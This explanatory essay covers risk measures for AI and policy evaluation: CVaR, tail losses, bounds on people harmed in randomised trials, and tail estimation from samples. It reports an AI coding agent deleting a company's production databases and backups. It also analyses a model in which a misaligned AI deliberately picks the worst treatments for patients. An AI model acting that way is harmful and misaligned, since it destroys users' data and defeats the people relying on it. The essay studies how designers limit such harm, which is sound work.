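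Insurers, whose business depends on pooling risks, treat correlated losses as a separate problem from the size of any one loss. In The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could bear a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), some insurers now exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers at once.

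### Irreversible losses

For losses to average out, the operator must also be able to carry on after each one. In April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, an AI coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The most recent surviving copy was three months old.

Suppose that a loss of 20 puts policy A's operator out of business. The chance of surviving 100 actions is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The operator takes about 20 actions on average before closing, and the expected total gain falls from 140 to about 28. The mean effect per action is still +1.4, but it leaves out the value of the later actions that a failure prevents. An evaluator can correct this by using the expected total gain over the whole period, so irreversibility is more of a problem for the mean per action than for averages in general.

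### Scores that are not utilities

Expected utility theory does not support maximising the average of seconds, dollars or benchmark points, because these are not utilities. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a language model manages a pension fund for teachers. The model chooses between a fund with a guaranteed return and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year for ten years.

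In one run the certain return was 6%. Claude Opus 5 calculated that the certain fund would grow to 1.79 times its starting value, while the other would grow to either 3.11 or 1.22 times, an average of 2.16. It still chose the certain fund, arguing that the pensions owed are essentially fixed and that a surplus helps less than a shortfall hurts. For example, if the fund must grow by 60% to pay its pensions, the certain fund always succeeds, while the other fails half the time.

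Most models in the study valued risky options at close to their average payoff in most of the realistic scenarios. Newer OpenAI models came closer than older ones to valuing a gamble with an average payoff of 10 tokens at 10 tokens. The researchers suspect that newer models increasingly solve such problems by computing an expected value, often treating the amount of a good as its utility. A model that does this will optimize whatever score it is given, so whoever sets the score has to build in the aversion to large losses. Because the experiments used only even odds, they give no direct evidence about how models handle rare disasters.

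### Losses that fall on particular people

An operator who takes 100 actions experiences the average of their effects, but if each action affects a different person, five people lose 20 each, and further actions do not offset their losses. The operator could compensate all five out of the total gain of 240 and have 140 left. This gives the mean some ethical weight where compensation is possible and actually happens, but a lost job or a medical injury may be impossible to compensate for.

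The average result can improve while some people face more risk. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a model by Peng and Garg (2024) of markets in which many employers use the same algorithm. In the model, sharing an algorithm can help applicants find suitable matches, but it makes results much more variable for those already at high risk. Whether anyone can establish which individuals an action harmed is a separate dispute, best discussed with the evidence from randomised trials.

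### The case against CVaR

These conditions show where the mean per action can mislead, but they don't establish that CVaR is the right replacement. One objection is that CVaR violates the *independence axiom*, on which expected utility theory rests. The axiom requires that if someone prefers X to Y, mixing each with the same chance of a third outcome Z does not reverse the preference.

*Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) explains the axiom with a driver who may have to cross a bridge before choosing between two routes. The chance that the bridge is closed should not affect which route is better once the driver is across. CVaR at α = 5% can break this rule. Suppose route X always makes the driver 5 minutes late, while route Y makes the driver 20 minutes late on 2% of days and is otherwise on time. The CVaR is −5 for X and (2% × −20)/5%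 = −8 for Y, so X ranks higher.

Now suppose the bridge is closed on half of all days, and on those days the driver takes a train that is always on time. Over all days, X still has a CVaR of −5, but Y's 20-minute delays now occur on only 1% of days, so its CVaR improves to −4. Y now ranks higher, although neither route has changed. The database agent switched plans after its inspection for the same reason. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making under Risk* (2026) calls a criterion *resolute* if it applies once to the total result. An agent that commits to its original plan avoids switching, but must then take route Y on days when X has the better CVaR.

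A defender of CVaR can answer that ordinary people break the axiom too. The economist Maurice Allais offered a choice between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain million. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. As Clatterbuck and colleagues explain, no assignment of utilities to the amounts of money fits both choices. A score that gives CVaR at α = 5% a weight of at least two-thirds and the mean the rest fits both. This makes it a plausible description of human preferences, although people's choices may be mistakes.

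The other objection is that CVaR does not depend on outcomes above the cut-off. Route X makes the driver 5 minutes late every day and Y only 0.4 minutes late on average, yet X has the better CVaR. If the baseline is to do nothing, doing nothing has an effect of 0 in every case and so a CVaR of 0, which is better than A's −20 or B's −4. Choosing by CVaR alone would therefore mean doing nothing and giving up the average gain of 1.4 per action that either policy provides.

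Ignoring the better runs also slows down training. A common method for training a policy on CVaR learns only from the trial runs below the cut-off, so at α = 5% it ignores about 19 runs in 20. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) says Greenberg and colleagues named this problem *blindness to success*. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) points out that the training signal can also disappear when all the sampled bad runs have the same result.

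### Three ways to keep the tail in view

The reply closest to expected utility theory uses a concave utility, in which losses count for more than gains of the same size. If every unit of loss counts *k* times, policy A scores 2.4 − *k* and policy B scores 1.8 − 0.4*k*. B ranks higher for any *k* above 1. A is worth running only if *k* is below 2.4, and B only if *k* is below 4.5. This score satisfies the independence axiom and uses every effect, but somebody has to choose *k*. An operator who cares only about the monthly total should also apply the utility to that total, where gains may already have cancelled out many small losses.

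Another reply is to combine the mean with CVaR. With a weight of *w* on CVaR at α = 5% and 1 − *w* on the mean, A beats doing nothing only if *w* is below about 6.5%, and B only if it is below about 26%. Equal weights are far more cautious than they sound, because under Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula each unit of loss below the cut-off counts 21 times as much as a unit above it.

Maximising the mean subject to a limit on CVaR has a similar interpretation. Andrieu, De Lara and Seck (2009), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions*, showed that someone who does this acts like a cautious maximiser of expected utility, who considers a family of utility functions that weigh losses more heavily and judges each option by the function least favourable to it. Choices made this way can still violate the independence axiom.

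The simplest reply is to report CVaR without maximising it. The axiom restricts preferences between gambles, and publishing the average of the worst 5% does not require a preference. The figure gives readers information about the worst cases that the mean leaves out, and they can weigh it according to their own attitudes to risk. This defence weakens once a company makes the figure a condition for release, because developers will then optimise it.

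### Whose attitude to risk should count

The choice of *k*, *w* and α depends on an attitude to risk, and the user, the developer and the people affected may disagree about it. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two roles for an AI agent. A *proxy* represents its user, like an assistant who answers someone's email, and should take risks as the user would. An *off-the-shelf tool* only has to produce good results, so its developer may set its attitude to risk or offer several to choose from.

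Their model for such a choice is a menu of investment portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab. In hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014, the conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, and the aggressive one returned 10.0% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A customer who sees both figures can choose without stating an attitude to risk in the abstract. This helps because the report finds that people's hypothetical choices between lotteries poorly predict their real ones.

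When the user's attitude to risk is unknown, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is a carpool driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to fix the seatbelts first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule counts exposure to a loss as worse than missing a gain, which is itself a risk-averse judgement. A client whose adviser is too cautious also loses something valuable.

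Current models differ in how they handle risk. In the experiments by Mikaelson and colleagues, Kimi K3 valued a gamble with an average payoff of 10 tokens at 9.60 when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a person. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 9.10 and 7.98. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the gamble at 9.50 in both cases, which is as close to risk neutrality as the test could measure. A company that replaces one model with another may therefore unintentionally change how much risk its customers bear.

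An evaluator can't rely on the user's attitude to risk alone when other people bear the losses. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is very averse to being late and whose self-driving car speeds to arrive on time. The speeding reduces the passenger's risk of a long delay but increases other road users' risk of injury. Developers share responsibility for such results, which gives them a reason to limit what users can choose. In these cases, the evaluator should at least measure the tail of effects on third parties separately from the tail of effects on the user.

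### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

Misalignment, where an AI pursues a goal other than its designer's, is a single fault that could make all the AI's decisions bad at once. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyses delegation by expected value and finds that delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational even when the AI is moderately misaligned, if it is knowledgeable or capable enough. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) instead study a designer who considers the best and worst cases.

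In their model, an AI decides which patients receive a treatment. Treating someone scores +1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and leaving someone untreated scores 0. The designer knows the success rate in each group of patients but not whether the AI is aligned, in which case it maximises the designer's score, or misaligned, in which case it minimises it. The designer can fix the share of each group that receives treatment, and can limit how much the AI's data reveal about who will benefit. A weight η expresses the designer's caution, and the designer maximises

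η × worst-case score + (1 − η) × best-case score.

Suppose treatment helps 4/9 of the patients in a group, and η is 5/8. If the AI has unlimited information and must treat 4/9 of the group, an aligned AI treats exactly the patients who benefit and scores +4/9, while a misaligned AI treats only patients who don't benefit and scores −4/9. The weighted score is −1/9, so the designer would do better to treat nobody.

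Suppose instead that the AI can never tell from the data that a patient's chance of benefiting is below 1/3, and that it must treat 1/6 of the group. An aligned AI can still find patients who are certain to benefit, so it scores +1/6. A misaligned AI, at worst, chooses patients with a 1/3 chance of benefiting and scores 1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/18. The weighted score is now +1/36, so delegation is worthwhile.

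Fudenberg and Liang call the set of best available combinations of best-case and worst-case scores the *risk-reward frontier*. With unlimited information, the frontier is a straight line along which each unit gained in the best case lowers the worst-case score by one unit. Changing the number of patients treated only moves the scores along this line. Limiting the information improves the trade-off. In the example, the designer then gains three units in the best case for each unit lost in the worst.

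The limits should be one-sided. Where treatment usually fails, the AI may see conclusive evidence that a patient will benefit but not that a patient won't. Where treatment usually works, the reverse holds, because the AI then has to identify the patients who should not be treated.

As designers accept more downside, they delegate decisions first about groups with uncertain outcomes, then about groups with more predictable ones. In the paper's example, the success rates are 4/9 for patients aged 18–39, 7/10 for those aged 40–75 and 1/10 for those over 75. The model's formulas imply that the designer should delegate decisions about the youngest group if η is below 0.90, the middle group if it is below about 0.71 and the oldest if it is below about 0.56. The designer has the most room to limit the harm a misaligned AI can do when the success rate is near one half.

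The model treats the AI as either completely aligned or completely misaligned. It covers a single round of decisions, so the designer can't learn from the AI's record. It also assumes the designer can choose exactly how informative the data are, which would be hard to guarantee for medical images or free-text notes.

CVaR can link the weight η to the probability of misalignment, although η is not itself that probability. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 4% chance of the worst case and otherwise expects the best one. The CVaR of the population's average score at α = 5% is then (4% × worst + 1% × best)/5%, which puts a weight of 0.8 on the worst case. At that weight, the designer delegates only the decisions about the youngest group. If the designer maximises the mean instead, the worst case gets a weight of 0.04, and the designer delegates the decisions about all three groups.

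## What randomised trials can show about people made worse off

A large enough randomised trial can measure the mean effect of a new action as precisely as needed. It cannot show how many people the new action makes worse off, because that number depends on how each person's outcome under the new action compares with their outcome under the alternative, and the trial observes only one of the two.

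### Why a perfect trial leaves the number open

Suppose an employment agency tests a new counselling programme on a very large number of job seekers. In the old programme 50% find work within six months, and in the new one 55% do, so the mean effect of switching is +5 percentage points. The switch harms those who would find work only under the old programme. Their share of all job seekers is the fraction negatively affected, or FNA. Both populations in this table would produce exactly these trial results:

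| Would find work under | Population with the fewest people harmed | Population with the most people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Both programmes | 50% | 5% |
| Only the old programme (harmed) | 0% | 45% |
| Only the new programme (helped) | 5% | 50% |
| Neither programme | 45% | 0% |

In either population, 50% would find work under the old programme and 55% under the new one. Mixtures of the two populations fit the results equally well, so the FNA could be anything from 0 to 45%. A larger trial would only make the estimates of 50% and 55% more precise.

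In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus proved that trial data determine the FNA only if, in almost every subgroup that the two policies treat differently, at least one of the actions has the same result for everyone. For example, if nobody with a certain disease survives untreated, a treatment cannot kill anyone who would have lived without it. This condition rarely holds for job seekers or website users.

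### Bounds for yes-or-no outcomes

Write μ₀ for the success rate under the old action and μ₁ for the rate under the new one. The trial then implies

max(μ₀ − μ₁, 0) ≤ FNA ≤ min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁).

If the new action lowers the success rate by 10 points, it must turn success into failure for at least 10% of people. The FNA can't exceed the share of people who would succeed under the old action or the share who would fail under the new one, because everyone harmed belongs to both groups.

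Recorded characteristics can narrow the range. The analyst applies the same limits within each subgroup and averages them over the population:

lower bound = −E min(μ₁ − μ₀, 0)

upper bound = E min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁),

where μ₀ and μ₁ are now the subgroup's own rates. Kallus proved that no method can improve on these bounds without further assumptions, because every value between them fits some population that would produce the same data.

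Suppose half of the job seekers in the example are graduates, and the trial recorded this:

| Group | Old programme | New programme | Mean effect | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 90% | 60% | −30 points | 30% | 40% |
| Non-graduates | 10% | 50% | +40 points | 0% | 10% |
| Everyone, using the groups | 50% | 55% | +5 points | 15% | 25% |
| Everyone, ignoring the groups | 50% | 55% | +5 points | 0% | 45% |

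The mean effect is still +5 points, but the agency now knows that at least 15% of its clients would find a job within six months only if it does not make the switch.

How much a characteristic narrows the bounds depends on how well it predicts the outcome. Within a subgroup, the gap between the bounds equals the smallest of μ₀, 1 − μ₀, μ₁ and 1 − μ₁. The gap is 10 points for both graduates and non-graduates, because each group has one rate that is 10 points from 0% or 100%. It is 45 points for the population as a whole. Splitting people by a characteristic unrelated to the outcome would leave the range at 0–45%.

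The agency could also offer the new programme to non-graduates only. The mean effect over all clients would rise to +20 points, and the FNA would lie between 0 and 5%. The lower bound is zero for any policy that changes the action only where the subgroup average improves, so a trial can never prove that such a policy harms anyone. Kallus warns that tailoring actions to every recorded characteristic is often impractical or ethically unacceptable, in which case an agency has to choose one programme for everyone.

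Similar bounds exist for graded outcomes such as income. If 40% of people earn less than €1,500 a month under the new programme and only 30% earn €1,500 or less under the old one, the switch must harm at least 10%. The same reasoning works for any cut-off, so the analyst searches each subgroup for the one that gives the highest lower bound. A similar search gives the upper bound.

All these bounds assume that one person's programme does not affect another person's result. If job seekers compete for the same vacancies, a programme could help its clients partly at the expense of people outside it. Neither the mean effect nor the FNA from a simple trial would then describe what happens when the agency switches everyone.

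### How bad the worst individual effects are

With yes-or-no outcomes, each individual effect is −1, 0 or +1, and two numbers determine their CVaR. Let *m* be the mean effect. The share of people helped is then *m* + FNA, and the share unaffected is 1 − *m* − 2 × FNA. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula takes the highest value of a bracket over all cut-offs, and here the peak must lie at one of the three possible effects:

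- A cut-off of −1 gives −1.
- A cut-off of 0 gives −FNA/α.
- A cut-off of +1 gives 1 − [2 × FNA + (1 − *m* − 2 × FNA)]/α, which simplifies to 1 − (1 − *m*)/α.

Hence

CVaR = max{−1, −FNA/α, 1 − (1 − *m*)/α}.

The lemma in Kallus's paper has *m* − 1 instead of 1 − *m* in the last term. This must be a sign error, because *m* − 1 would make CVaR larger than +1, the best effect anyone can have, and the steps of the proof lead to the version above.

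CVaR is −1 when the people harmed fill the whole tail. If they don't, unaffected people fill the rest and the middle term applies. The last term matters only when the tail is so large that it also includes people whom the switch helps. In the graduate example, the formula gives the following values:

| Tail level α | CVaR of subgroup average effects | CVaR of individual effects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.30 | −1 |
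| 20% | −0.30 | between −1 and −0.75 |
| 50% | −0.30 | between −0.50 and −0.30 |
| 80% | −0.04 | −0.19 |

At α = 10%, the trial determines CVaR exactly because at least 15% of people lose a job, which is more than enough to fill the worst-affected 10%. The trial does not determine the exact FNA. An analyst who looked only at subgroup averages would report −0.30 and greatly understate the danger.

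The CVaR of subgroup averages can understate harm but never overstate it. Kallus explains in *Treatment Effect Risk* that CVaR is the lowest average effect in any fraction α of the population. Subgroup averages distinguish people only by their recorded characteristics, so the calculation may miss the worst-affected fraction and give a figure that is too high. A clearly negative figure is therefore good evidence of harm, but one that isn't negative does little to rule harm out.

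For graded outcomes, subgroup averages alone place no limit on how much worse individual effects could be, so an analyst has to assume something about the spread of effects within subgroups. If nobody's effect falls more than *b* below their subgroup's average, the CVaR of individual effects is at most *b* lower than the CVaR of the averages. Kallus also shows that the gap between the two CVaRs is at most the average standard deviation of individual effects within subgroups, divided by 2α. At α = 5%, this bound is ten times that average standard deviation, which is usually too loose to help.

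### The French job-counselling study

Kallus applied these methods to a hypothetical switch from private to public counselling, using data from the French trial by Behaghel and colleagues. The mean effect of the switch was +1.22 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. A policymaker might accept that result if the public programme were cheaper.

Kallus then used characteristics recorded before the trial, such as age, education, work experience, family, region and national origin, to estimate the average effect of the switch on each kind of job seeker. After sorting the job seekers by these estimates, Kallus concluded with 90% confidence that the switch would have a negative average effect on a group containing 56% of them.

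The 56% is the size of a group whose average effect is negative, not the share of people the switch harmed. Such a group can include subgroups that gain, as long as others lose more. In the graduate example, the same calculation would give a negative average effect for a group of almost 87.5% of job seekers, made up of all the graduates and almost three-quarters of the non-graduates. Yet every non-graduate subgroup gains on average, and the switch harms at most 25% of people.

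Even within a subgroup that loses on average, most people may have the same result under either programme. An average effect of −1 percentage point could mean that one person in a hundred misses out on a job they would otherwise have found and that the switch affects nobody else.

The success rates in the trial rule out a figure of 56%. Kallus describes the gain of 1.22 points as a 4.9% increase, which implies that about 25% of people found work in the private programme. Only those people could be made worse off by the switch, so the FNA cannot be much above 25%. A positive mean effect alone gives a weaker limit of 50%, because it implies that more people were helped than harmed.

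The stronger evidence of individual harm is the lower bound on the FNA, which Kallus estimated from the same trial. For the switch from private to public counselling, this bound is zero without the recorded characteristics but positive when they are included, as is the lower end of its confidence interval. Some people would therefore lose from the switch. However, the characteristics predicted results only weakly and narrowed the range of possible FNA values only a little.

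The conclusion about the 56% also depends on which characteristics the analyst uses. When Kallus kept only age, leaving school early, African national origin and living in the Paris region, the analysis found no significant harm. A company that records little about its users could run the same test, find no significant harm and wrongly take this as evidence that its system is safe.

### Narrowing the range by assuming a correlation

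People who do well under one action often do well under the other too. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, use this to narrow the bounds. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's two outcomes within a subgroup. For yes-or-no outcomes, it determines the subgroup's FNA completely:

FNA = μ₀(1 − μ₁) − ρ × √[μ₀(1 − μ₀)μ₁(1 − μ₁)].

A higher correlation ρ means fewer people harmed. The correlation can't be estimated from the data, but an expert may be willing to say that it isn't negative. In medicine, for example, a patient in poor health tends to do badly with or without a treatment. If ρ is at least zero, the FNA is at most μ₀(1 − μ₁). In the job example, this limit is 36% for graduates and 5% for non-graduates, and the range for everyone shrinks from 15–25% to 15–20.5%.

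Wu and colleagues applied the method to right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the artery that leads to the lungs. They used records of 5,735 critically ill patients from five American medical centres, 2,184 of whom had the procedure within a day of entering intensive care. The patients were not randomised, so the analysis assumes that 72 recorded characteristics account for every reason why doctors chose the procedure for sicker patients.

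Under that assumption, the procedure lowered 30-day survival by 5.5 percentage points on average. The FNA lay between 7.4% and 29.0%, and ruling out negative correlations lowered the upper limit to 20.7%. The lower limit is above 5.5% because some kinds of patient seemed to benefit, which offset about 2 points of the loss in the average. Each further increase of 0.1 in the assumed correlation would lower the estimate by about another 1.9 points.

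An upper limit on ρ has the opposite effect and can imply harm even when every subgroup average is positive. Suppose a treatment raises survival from 25% to 50%. The ordinary lower bound on the FNA is zero. If an expert assumes that ρ is no higher than 0.3, the treatment must kill at least 6% of patients. Wu and colleagues call this paradoxical, but the lower bound is above zero only because of the expert's assumption. If another expert allowed ρ to be as high as 0.58, the lower bound would return to zero, and no trial of this kind could show which expert was right.

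Assuming that ρ isn't negative seems reasonable in many medical settings but needs more care elsewhere. ρ is a correlation within subgroups, after recorded characteristics have accounted for much of what makes people do well or badly under both actions. For example, weekly counselling might help job seekers who need prompting and annoy those who search well alone. Among job seekers with the same record, those who succeed under one programme could then be the ones who fail under the other.

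### Harm in a sequence of decisions

Many AI systems act repeatedly on the same person, and each action changes the situation for the next. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the idea of individual harm to this setting. It defines the *harm rate* as the probability that an action leaves a person with a worse immediate outcome than a reference action would have in the same situation.

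In their example, four patients each choose between surgery and medication twice. Operating on everyone both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Operating only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to one quarter.

With real data, Li and colleagues have to assume how a person's two outcomes are related. They do this with a *copula*, a formula that joins two separate distributions into one. In its normal version, the harm rate depends on the difference between the two expected outcomes, their spreads and an assumed correlation. If an action is better than the reference by 1 on average, and outcomes under both have a standard deviation of 3, the harm rate is 41% with a correlation of 0 and 23% with a correlation of 0.9, even though the data are identical.

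Their training method subtracts a penalty proportional to the estimated harm rate from each recorded outcome, then applies a standard learning algorithm to the adjusted outcomes. They tested it on 60 months of records for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with four possible drug combinations. With an assumed correlation of 0 and a penalty weight of 3, the estimated outcome fell from 6.06 to 5.32 and the harm rate from 26.8% to 12.2%. Raising the weight to 7 lowered the outcome to 5.10 and the harm rate to 6.5%. The policy behind the recorded treatments did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38.3%.

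These results show a plausible trade-off between average outcome and harm, but the harm rates were calculated from an assumed copula rather than observed. The sensitivity analysis is also less reassuring than it looks, because Li and colleagues report the same 26.8% for the unpenalised policy at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1, although by their own formula the harm rate should change with the correlation. The measure also compares only immediate outcomes, so a drug that works well this month but causes resistance later would not count as harm when the patient takes it, even though it would lower the expected total.

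### Whether individual harm should guide decisions

People disagree about whether the FNA should affect a choice, even if it could be measured. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that it should. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Both drugs give a survival rate of 80%, but the mild drug kills no one, while half of the patients killed by the risky drug, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it.

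Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the mild drug. They build on a philosophical account in which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Their measure of harm is the expected amount by which the outcome falls short of what a default action would have given. For survival it equals the FNA, and for graded outcomes it is the expected loss calculated from individual effects. They also prove that

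mean effect = expected benefit − expected harm.

Each drug has a mean effect of +30 points. The mild drug saves 30% of patients and harms none, while the risky one saves 40% and harms 10%. The mild drug ranks higher under any rule that gives harm more weight than an equal benefit.

The two drugs would produce the same results in a trial that recorded only survival. With either drug, half of the untreated patients and 80% of the treated ones would survive, so the FNA could lie anywhere between 0 and 20%. The correlation in Wu and colleagues' formula is 0.5 for the mild drug and 0 for the risky one. Richens and colleagues therefore require a causal model, which specifies how each person's outcome would change under a different action. Using such a model, fitted to trial data on drug doses, they found that choosing doses by their mean effect led to needless harm, and that their own criterion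 reduced the harm without making the treatment less effective. These findings depend on how accurately the model describes outcomes that nobody observed.

The opposing view is that a decision-maker should compare the distribution of outcomes under each action and ignore which person gets which outcome. Kallus quotes the economists Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge, who hold that policy choice "should be governed by preferences of the policymaker over these distributions". A patient's position partly supports this view. Someone who has the disease and doesn't know how they would respond has an 80% chance of survival with either drug, so if survival is all they care about, they have no reason to pay extra for the mild one.

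Kallus answers that this treats the population as a lottery from which the policymaker draws outcomes, when fairness should focus on the people who receive them. Some people may lose even if the new distribution is better at every level. For example, if two people swap incomes and everyone then gains €100, the income distribution improves but one of the two may be much poorer.

The FNA can also include chance differences in outcomes that nobody would call harm. Kallus gives an example in which the outcomes with and without the action are independent and each is a success half the time, so the mean effect is zero and the FNA is 25%. Suppose an agency moves its appointments from Monday to Tuesday, and whether a client finds work depends on whom they happen to meet on the way. With Kallus's probabilities, a quarter of clients would have found work only with the Monday appointment and a quarter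 only with the Tuesday one. The definition counts the first quarter as harmed by the change, although no client had a reason to object to it beforehand.

Much of the intuition about the risky drug comes from knowing that it poisons people, which doctors usually learn from how patients die and from side effects. Wu and colleagues discuss Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a trial of 1,690 patients, it lowered mortality from 31% to 25%, and American regulators approved it in 2001. Those survival figures are compatible with an FNA anywhere from 0 to 25%, so they cannot show whether the drug harmed anyone. But a separate analysis found that serious bleeding was 1.5 percentage points more common with the drug, which means that at least 1.5% of patients had a serious bleed they would otherwise have avoided.

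Wu and colleagues suggest that regulators could approve a drug only if the lower bound on its fraction negatively affected (FNA) is small enough or its benefit clearly exceeds that bound. Xigris is weak support for such a rule, because the manufacturer withdrew it in 2011 after it failed to show a survival benefit, which is a problem with its mean effect.

### Counting subgroups that lose on average

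The two sides have less to disagree about when a recognisable group of people can expect to lose. In the job example, the graduates' chance of finding work would fall from 90% to 60%, and each of them could object to the switch before it happened. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2025), in *Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization*, propose a measure of this kind, the *average conditional risk*, which is the share of the population in subgroups whose expected result is worse under the new policy than under the existing one.

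In one example, two policies each improve the average result by 1. The first raises the result by 4 for half the population and lowers it by 2 for the other half, so its average conditional risk is 50%. The second raises the result by 1 for everyone, so its risk is zero. A randomised trial can in principle determine average conditional risk, because the measure requires only subgroup averages.

Average conditional risk can be much higher or much lower than the FNA. The job-counselling switch harms 15–25% of people, but its average conditional risk is 50% because that measure counts every graduate, including those who would find work either way. By contrast, Wu and colleagues describe a drug that helps 80% of one subgroup and harms the other 20%, while in another subgroup it helps 60% and harms nobody. The average effect is +0.6 in both subgroups, so the average conditional risk is zero. Defining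 subgroups by more characteristics can also change the figure, since a subgroup that gains on average may contain a smaller one that loses.

Jia and colleagues limit the measure when they search for a new policy. For each subgroup and action, they estimate the probability that the action would do worse than the existing policy. They then maximise the expected result while keeping the average of these probabilities below a chosen level. The limit therefore discourages actions with uncertain effects as well as those with harmful ones.

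This caution can mean giving up large expected gains. In a variation on their example, suppose that a treatment has an estimated effect of 10 with a standard deviation of 10 in half of the population, and an estimated effect of 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the other half. The chance that treatment does harm on average is 16% in the first half and almost zero in the second. Treating everyone gives an overall risk of about 8%. A limit of 5% would therefore allow treating everyone with an expected gain of 1, but not everyone with an expected gain of 10.

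Jia and colleagues mainly apply their method to a scoring system that the American military used in the Vietnam War. The system combined survey data into a security score from 1 to 5 for each region, and air force commanders gave low-scoring regions priority when choosing targets. An earlier study by Dell and Querubin found that the air strikes were largely counter-productive. Jia and colleagues searched for new scoring tables that would have improved security, the economy and civic life without making too many regions worse off. The resulting tables rated most regions as more secure and gave more weight to economic and political conditions than to military ones.

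This study was also not a randomised trial. The existing system gave the same score to every region with the same survey data, so the researchers had no comparable regions with different scores. They had to extrapolate from a statistical model, and their estimate of the risk of making a region worse off depends on that model as well as on the data. An agency that randomised some of its borderline decisions could estimate the same risk with fewer assumptions.

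## Estimating the downside from samples and logged decisions

An evaluator who can run the policy and the baseline on the same case can observe the individual effect, but only for a sample of cases. Estimating the two downside measures usually takes a larger sample than estimating the mean, because they depend on rare cases.

### How few cases the tail contains

In a test of 200 cases, the worst 5% is ten cases. Planning software may have even less data. Han, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantile Propagation Planning for Budgeted Tail-Risk Evaluation* that if a planner simulates each plan only five times, the single worst run determines its estimate of CVaR at α = 10%.

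A CVaR estimate based on ten tail cases can be misleading. Policy A, for example, has an effect of −20 in 5% of cases, so its true CVaR at α = 5% is −20. A sample of 200 contains ten of these bad cases on average, but about one sample in eight contains six or fewer. Zeros then fill the rest of the ten-case tail, and the estimated CVaR is −12 or better. Samples with more than ten bad cases don't compensate, because the estimate can never fall below −20. Over many samples, the estimates average about −17.6.

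Small samples make the tail look too mild for other policies as well. CVaR is the highest value of Rockafellar and Uryasev's bracket over all cut-offs, and the cut-off that maximizes it in a sample partly fits that sample's random variation, so the estimate is too high on average. The sample share of negative-effect actions does not have this bias, but it is imprecise. With 200 cases and a true share of 5%, its standard error is 1.5 percentage points.

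A sample with no negative effects only puts an upper limit on their true share. If that share is *p*, the chance of seeing no negative effect in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% when *p* is above about 3/*n*, so the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, 200 cases with no negative effect rule out a share above 1.5%, and ruling out a share above 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single negative effect raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. If the cases resemble one another, such as 200 queries to the same database, they provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

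### Confidence limits for CVaR

Limits on CVaR are harder to obtain because the sample doesn't show how large the unseen losses might be. Suppose a policy has an effect of −1,000,000 in 0.1% of cases. These cases lower CVaR at α = 5% by about 20,000, but a test of 1,000 cases would include none of them 37% of the time. A lower limit that assumes nothing about the shape of the tail therefore requires a known bound on the worst possible effect. For example, a database has such a bound if it cancels any query after a minute.

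The *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality*, or DKW, describes how far a sample can be from the distribution it came from. For any value *t*, compare the share of sampled effects at or below *t* with the true share. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share does not exceed the sampled one at any *t* by more than

ε = √[ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)].

For *n* = 1,000 and δ = 5%, ε is about 3.9 percentage points. The worst distribution that fits the sample is the observed one with the best 3.9% of effects moved to the worst possible value. That value then fills 3.9 of the 5 percentage points in the tail, so the data determine only the other 1.1.

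Suppose an evaluator records 1,000 actions of policy B, 100 with an effect of −4 and 900 with +2, and a time limit rules out any effect below −60. The lower limit on CVaR at α = 5% is

(3.87 × −60 + 1.13 × −4)/5 ≈ −47,

although the CVaR in the sample is −4. With fewer than about 600 cases, ε is more than 5 points and the lower limit is −60 whatever the data show. At α = 1%, an evaluator needs about 15,000 cases before the data make any difference.

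An older method subtracts a fixed margin, the range of possible effects times ε/α, from the estimate. For policy B this gives a limit of −52. With 300 cases it would give −92, well below the worst possible effect. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (Liang and Luo, 2023) proves that calculating CVaR from the worst distribution that fits the sample never gives a looser limit than the fixed margin and takes hardly any more computation.

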